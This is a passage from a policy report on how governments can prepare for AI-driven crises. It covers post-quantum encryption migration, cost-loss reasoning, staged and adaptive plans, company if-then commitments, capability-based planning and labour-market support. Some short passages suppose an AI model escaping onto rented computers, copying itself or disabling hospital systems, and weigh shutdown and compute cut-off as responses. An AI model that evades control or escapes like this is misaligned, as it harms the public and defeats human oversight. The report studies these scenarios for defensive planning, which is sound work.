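| Progress by June 2026 | Over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare | Early pilots only |

According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic had post-quantum encryption by December. Most of the people responsible for that traffic did nothing beyond letting their browsers update automatically.

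NIST's early start saved years. The contest and the writing of the standards took about eight years, so if NIST had begun on the day of the NSA's warning and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in late 2034. An emergency would have sped up the work, but cryptographers learn to trust a method by trying and failing to break it, which takes time. A rushed agency might have chosen Rainbow. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to migrate within seven months only because the standards were already finished.

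Much work remained. Signatures are harder to replace because browsers, servers and certificate issuers all have to change together, and the new signatures are larger, which slows some connections. Cloudflare did not expect broad support for them until 2027 or later. Routers, firewalls, email and databases were also behind. The June order set no deadline for privately owned power stations or hospitals and did not define what it meant to "transition" a system. If a server offers the new method but still accepts the old one, an attacker may be able to force the connection back to the old one.

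Some data can no longer be protected, because nobody can re-encrypt copies that spies have already stored. The new methods may also develop flaws, so organisations need to be able to replace them without rebuilding their systems. *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026) gives this advice and warns that cryptography is developing more quickly than people are used to.

It is too early to say how much harm the work has prevented. The companies and governments have kept the details secret, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the weaknesses. Early work greatly shortened the response, but whether the response was worth all the resources spent on it depends on how dangerous the weaknesses are.

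### Which preparation has the best evidence

The best evidence for preparing in advance comes from storm-resistant houses, cyclone shelters and other physical protection against recurring hazards. Researchers can observe many storms, and in Florida they could compare houses built before and after a change in the law.

The next best evidence supports doing the slow, cheap early stages of a response in advance. Encryption standards, emergency approval for tests and a stored vaccine all saved or could have saved months or years, and they left people free to decide later whether to take the expensive step. These are only a few cases, but in each it is clear how preparation would save time. South Korea's experience gives some support for building general abilities such as testing and contact tracing, though its good results had other causes too.

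The evidence is much weaker for detailed single-scenario plans and for scores that count what a country has on paper. The year 2000 computer repairs fall in between, because repairing critical systems was very probably worthwhile but checking everything else probably was not.

The evidence for preparation is strongest for the dangers least like a fast, severe AI scenario, which would have few or no precedents. But planners don't have to wait for a disaster to measure how long a response takes. A benefits office can time how long it takes to pay 10,000 invented claimants, change its procedures and run the exercise again. If the time falls from six weeks to one, the preparation has shortened the response by five weeks.

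## How much should be prepared when the odds are small and disputed?

Saving five weeks is useful to the benefits office only if the flood of claims might really come, and its managers have other uses for the money. Meteorologists have a simple rule for such decisions, called the cost-loss rule. Prepare if

probability × loss × share of the loss avoided > cost of preparing.

A fruit grower who can save all of a $10,000 crop from frost by spending $500 on heating should do it whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

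Economists on average gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that rapid progress would do a country $100 billion of damage, and that preparation would prevent 30% of it. Preparing is then worth up to

0.14 × $100 billion × 0.30 = $4.2 billion.

There is about a six in seven chance that rapid progress won't come and the money will look wasted. A minister who spent $3 billion would then probably face years of questions, even though the decision was a good one.

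The same preparation is worth only $0.6 billion if the chance is 2%, and $12 billion if it is 40%. A $3 billion programme breaks even at 10%, so people who estimate 14% and 40% should both support it. If a $0.5 billion programme prevented as much damage, it would break even at 1.7%, and even someone who estimates 2% should support it. People often don't need to agree on the odds before they buy the cheapest protection.

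The 14% is the chance of a technical achievement, though, and the damage might not follow. If it followed only half the time, the right figure would be 7%, and the $3 billion programme would no longer be worthwhile. But slower progress could also damage an unprepared country. The rule counts a dollar lost in a disaster the same as a dollar spent beforehand. People who buy insurance reject that, because losing a house hurts far more than paying many small premiums.

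When the odds are disputed and the decision cannot wait, a planner can use an average. If 2% and 40% seem equally credible, the average is 21%, and the programme is worth $3.3 billion after costs. If a study could show which figure was right before anyone committed the money, the planner would prepare only if it was 40%, and the expected value would rise to 0.5 × ($12 billion − $3 billion), or $4.5 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $1.2 billion, provided it finishes in time.

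### The value of waiting

Acting now on the 14% estimate is worth $4.2 billion minus the $3 billion cost, or $1.2 billion. A government that waits until it is certain saves the $3 billion in the 86% of cases where rapid progress never comes, but late preparation prevents less damage. If it prevents only 10% of the loss, waiting is worth

0.14 × ($10 billion − $3 billion) = $0.98 billion,

which is slightly worse than acting now. If it still prevents 20%, waiting is worth 0.14 × ($20 billion − $3 billion), or $2.38 billion, about twice as much as acting now. The two choices are equal when late preparation prevents about 11.6% of the loss.

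These calculations assume that officials eventually learn for certain whether rapid progress is coming, that preparing later costs no more than preparing now, and that preparation brings no other benefits. If the price instead doubles in an emergency because every country is hiring the same experts, waiting is worth $1.96 billion in the 20% case. If the price stays the same but the warning sign misses a fifth of real cases and gives a false alarm in a tenth of the others, waiting is worth $1.65 billion. Either problem alone leaves waiting ahead of acting now, but together they cut its value to $1.05 billion.

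Speed matters because a late response can prevent less when change is fast. A pension system may lose little by waiting for certainty about a thirty-year trend, but a bank can fail before its regulator is certain that a run is under way.

Governments can also divide the work. Suppose one spends $0.5 billion now on the slow early stages, such as drafting laws and correcting records. It spends another $2.5 billion only if rapid progress arrives, and together the two stages prevent 25% of the loss. This plan is worth

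0.14 × ($25 billion − $2.5 billion) − $0.5 billion = $2.65 billion.

Ordering a vaccine and storing it until a pandemic is confirmed works the same way.

### Planning without agreed odds

The table shows the value of each plan after costs, in billions of dollars. Waiting here means preparing late and preventing 10% of the loss.

| Chance of rapid progress | Prepare fully now | Prepare in stages | Wait for certainty |
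|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.40 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| 14% | 1.20 | 2.65 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 9.00 | 8.50 | 2.80 |

Preparing in stages is at most $0.5 billion worse than the best plan in the same row, while full preparation can be $2.5 billion worse and waiting can be $6.2 billion worse. People who disagree about the odds could therefore all accept the staged plan, even though two of the three would slightly prefer something else.

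Robust decision making is a method for finding plans like this. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in a 2003 book for RAND. Analysts simulate a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, then change the plan and test it again. They ask only at the end how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be the better choice. In the example, staged preparation is best for any probability between about 3% and 33%, and people can agree on a range much more easily than on a single number.

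A water agency in southern California tested its long-term supply plan this way. The plan did badly mainly when less rain fell, imports shrank and less water soaked into the ground, all at the same time. Managers could then watch for those conditions. But they had a reasonable model of where their water came from, and nobody has a comparable model of how AI will change a court or a labour market. Analysts also can't test a plan against a failure they haven't imagined.

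Even without a model, planners can ask which measures depend on when advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues think that whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, a government needs technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. By contrast, they think aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it arrives later.

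### Triggers and if-then commitments

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, what to watch, and what to do when the observations change. London's 2012 flood plan is a well-known example. Engineers monitor the sea level and the condition of the flood defences. They don't have to decide yet whether to build a new Thames barrier, but they have worked out how long building one would take and set the decision date early enough to finish it in time. If the sea rises faster than expected, they bring the date forward.

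What to watch for depends on the danger. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what an AI system can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before most people have access to it. Help for workers can wait until job losses are observed, as long as the offices and payment systems already exist. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that observing and then adjusting may be unrealistic if advanced AI arrives within a few years, because the important decisions would come before the evidence.

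AI companies have adopted a version of this called if-then commitments. For example, a company may promise that if a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, then it will not release the model without specified safeguards. Nobody has to predict when a model will become that capable. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies set quite different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

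Uncertainty about a threshold can prevent cooperation. In experiments published in 2014, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Groups usually succeeded when they knew fairly precisely how much was needed, and usually failed when the amount was very uncertain. Each person could hope that the true amount was low or that someone else would pay. AI companies also compete for customers, so a company that stops at an ambiguous result may lose business to one that continues. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 so that any slowdown depends on rivals taking verifiable measures.

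Parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance who will judge the evidence and what will happen during a dispute. In May 2025 Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule that out. Acting before the question is settled produces more false alarms, but it removes the temptation to keep arguing while the model stays on sale. A government that wants to rely on such voluntary commitments needs staff to check them and legal power to enforce them.

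### AI forecasts as a warning system

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced a public dashboard on which four leading AI models regularly estimate the risk of catastrophe. At launch, the models' median estimate was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. Human experts answering a similar question a few months earlier had given 0.3% and 2%.

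AI models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring and repeat this after every major news event, so the dashboard may be useful for spotting changes. The institute also asks the models what they would forecast if AI capabilities in six months were well above their central estimate. Under that assumption, their estimate of the risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

The level of the forecasts deserves less trust. The models have matched superforecasters on questions that resolve soon, but nobody can yet score a forecast of a catastrophe in 2050. The four estimates for that date ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The dashboard uses the highest-scoring eligible models, so the set changes as companies release new ones. If a new model with an estimate of 7.5% replaced the one with an estimate of 1.5%, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75%, even though nothing else had changed. The models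 may also share errors because they were trained on much of the same text. A sudden rise would justify an investigation by officials, but not the automatic shutdown of an AI system.

### Starting from what a government must be able to do

For decades, armed forces have planned around capabilities that would help in many different crises, instead of preparing for the most likely one. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied this approach, called capability-based planning, to four types of AI crisis.

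To get a varied set of scenarios, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions for each type. For cyberattacks, they asked whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated in a few hands, and whether AI takes the decisive step without human approval. They then looked for a scenario to match each of the eight possible combinations of answers. One combination would fit a hostile state whose officers approve every attack, and another a widely used AI agent that disables hospital computers by accident. Where several scenarios matched, they chose the most severe.

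They listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. For each scenario, a rater first asks three screening questions about a capability. Would it meet a need? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? The rater then gives it one to three points for effectiveness and one to three for the harm it would do to others.

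A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The paper uses five.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps, and its only costs are money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps, and the response would fail without it |
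| Worst case | It helps and has no substitute in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

The pilot's two leading capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules require only partial effectiveness, so many of the same capabilities are bound to rank highly under them. Under the fifth, which requires decisive effect, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, and restricting the use of an AI system already in service came first with 32%.

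The raters thought that a government could not usually improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities they assessed, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of them at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time. This estimate depends on a small team's judgement that nothing could substitute for a missing capability in crises that have never happened.

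The pilot shows that the method is workable and raises useful questions, such as who would notice an AI system copying itself to rented computers and who could legally shut those computers down. The pilot covered too few capabilities and had too few raters to provide a reliable ranking. The method also leaves out costs, so it can't show a finance ministry how much to spend, and it doesn't specify when to act. Leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, because the mix of scenarios still affects the weighting. If eight of 30 scenarios concern cyberattacks, cyberattacks get over a quarter of the weight.

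Two of the paper's recommendations cost very little. Governments should name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and should check which working relationships they already have with AI companies, software suppliers and allied regulators. A list of contacts would pass the cost-loss test even if a crisis were very unlikely. The paper cites research by Chatham House, a think tank, which found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 rather than beforehand.

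### What governments had ready by late 2026

The British government has a well-developed system for planning ahead, but it treats AI mainly as a slow-moving problem. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that officials estimate each risk's likelihood and impact over the next two to five years and describe a reasonable worst case. A lead department must then plan for that case.

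The July 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, according to Defence Online (2026). BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) lists a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as the edition's most severe risks. AI instead appears in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* as a long-term trend, alongside others such as climate change and an ageing population. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the science and technology department has a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios.

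This classification limits how Britain prepares for a sudden AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues write that the National Capabilities Assessment is the only current route for doing so. In 2026 the assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a "red team" tried to find weaknesses in it. But no organisation is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

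Officials have made more general preparations that could still help. The UK government (2025) describes internal operational plans that divide the work on each catastrophic risk between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*, says independent experts will examine the plans for the most significant risks. In January 2026 the government sent emergency alerts to about 500,000 people before a storm, and it could use the same system if an AI-assisted attack cut off electricity.

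In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for the whole government to use. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* describes them as tools for testing policies, "not predictions". *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that they are meant to make policy more robust. The scenarios describe possible worlds, so each department still has to work out what it would do in them.

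Ministers have only recently begun to treat the subject as urgent. Freedman (2026), in *What's Plan B?*, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. The government had also commissioned a review of youth unemployment, which acknowledged that AI could have a large effect but assumed there would be plenty of jobs. In December, the Institute for Government published further advice for Burnham's government in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

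American and European rules focus on making companies report incidents. California has required reports of serious AI safety incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues date the EU's main reporting duty from August 2026, but that duty covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for them. The EU has imposed a similar duty on makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents.

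A report is useful only if its recipient can act on it. Suppose a company tells an emergency office that one of its models has escaped onto rented computers in three countries. The office has to check whether this is true, find the computers, and persuade or compel their owners to switch them off. Reporting laws specify what the company must do, but they usually don't specify how the government should respond.

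Exercises can expose such gaps. The UK has held its largest ever national pandemic exercise, and in 2024 the American cybersecurity agency ran a tabletop exercise on AI incidents with companies. Chan and colleagues recommend war games about a sudden acceleration in AI progress, and written emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability and loss of control. But an exercise achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. In 2016 British officials practised for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and by June 2020 they had fully carried out only eight of its 22 recommendations.

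### Income support and retraining

Economists have estimated what some preparations for job losses would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about six policies separately. The most popular was retraining for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, which 71.8% of economists supported and 19.9% opposed. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to economic growth in 2030 and one point to labour force participation, or about 2.76 million workers. They gave only a 10% chance that the government would introduce it.

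We can put this into the cost-loss rule. In the rapid scenario, economists expect participation to fall by 3.5 points by 2030, from 62.6% to 59.1%, so retraining would offset a little under 30% of the fall. If each extra worker is worth $50,000 a year to the country (an invented figure), the programme is worth up to

0.14 × 2.76 million × $50,000 ≈ $19 billion a year,

before counting any benefit if progress is slower.

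But the one-point gain is a forecast, and real programmes have often disappointed. A large randomised study of federally funded training in the United States found no increase in earnings after 30 months. Retraining also depends on there being jobs to train for, and Sarma and colleagues warn that comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

Economists were less enthusiastic about paying people directly. They expected a universal basic income to reduce participation by two points, and 37.4% supported it while 38.2% opposed it. But participation is a poor test of this policy, which is mainly meant to support people whether or not they work. Economists and the public disagreed more about other proposals. A guaranteed government job had the support of 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists, and 45.9% of economists opposed a tax on computing power. The remaining two policies were modernised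 unemployment insurance and a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which would spend about $120 billion a year of public money on research and infrastructure. Economists expected the AI project to raise growth by as much as retraining would.

A government could build the payment system now and switch on larger payments only when needed. Sarma and colleagues point out that the legal and administrative work for better unemployment insurance or portable benefits takes years. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high enough. That trigger might fail in a rapid AI scenario, because economists expect unemployment of only about 6% while millions of people stop looking for work. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better trigger, although it would also respond to changes unrelated to AI, such as more parents staying at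 home.

### The case against preparing more

Money spent preparing for a possible AI crisis is not available for people who need help today. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed regulation can protect large companies from competition and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions it prevents. The cost-loss rule can account for this if "cost" means the value of the best alternative. If a $3 billion programme is worth $4.2 billion, but the same money would do $5 billion of good in hospitals, the money should go to hospitals.

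Preparations are easier to justify when they are also useful now. If a faster benefits system costs $3 billion but saves $1 billion in ordinary years, its net cost is $2 billion, and the break-even chance of rapid progress falls from 10% to 6.7%. This favours better records and skilled staff over equipment that would be stored unused until an AI crisis.

Emergency powers carry a different kind of risk, because officials can abuse them even if the emergency never happens. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that uses a power to slow AI research against every company except one it favours. Suppose a power to shut down AI systems would prevent $10 billion of damage in a scenario with a 14% chance, so its expected benefit is $1.4 billion. If there is a 5% chance that officials will abuse it and do $40 billion of damage, the expected harm is $2 billion, and the country is better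 off without it. If independent courts and short expiry dates cut the chance of abuse to 1%, the expected harm falls to $0.4 billion and the power is worth having. These figures are guesses, but legislators who leave out the chance of abuse are treating it as zero.

Philosophers raise a more basic problem with multiplying probabilities by losses. Suppose someone claims that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 100 trillion future lives. Multiplying gives 100,000 lives, so the project would rank above almost any vaccine programme, however weak the evidence for the claim. Anyone could make another project rank higher still by imagining a larger number of lives. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI, that vague appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any level of spending.

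A government could ignore every risk below some minimum probability. British officials do this in their classified assessment, with a minimum of one in 100,000 a year according to Mengesha and colleagues. Any such line is somewhat arbitrary, since a risk just above it may get millions in funding while one just below it gets nothing. Many risks below the line can also add up to a large one.

Most of the disputed AI risks are far above that line. The experts' 0.3% chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 is roughly one in 1,500 a year, more than 60 times the British minimum. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be above the minimum. The estimate could be wrong by more than that, but governments already plan for risks of this size.

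A more useful safeguard is to ask how the money would reduce the danger. The size of the possible loss is only one part of the rule, and people can't spend usefully against a danger they don't know how to reduce. If a $100 trillion loss has a 1% chance of happening, a proposal that would prevent one-millionth of it is worth at most $1 million. Anyone proposing a preparation should therefore be able to explain, step by step, what it would change, and show in an exercise that at least the first steps work.
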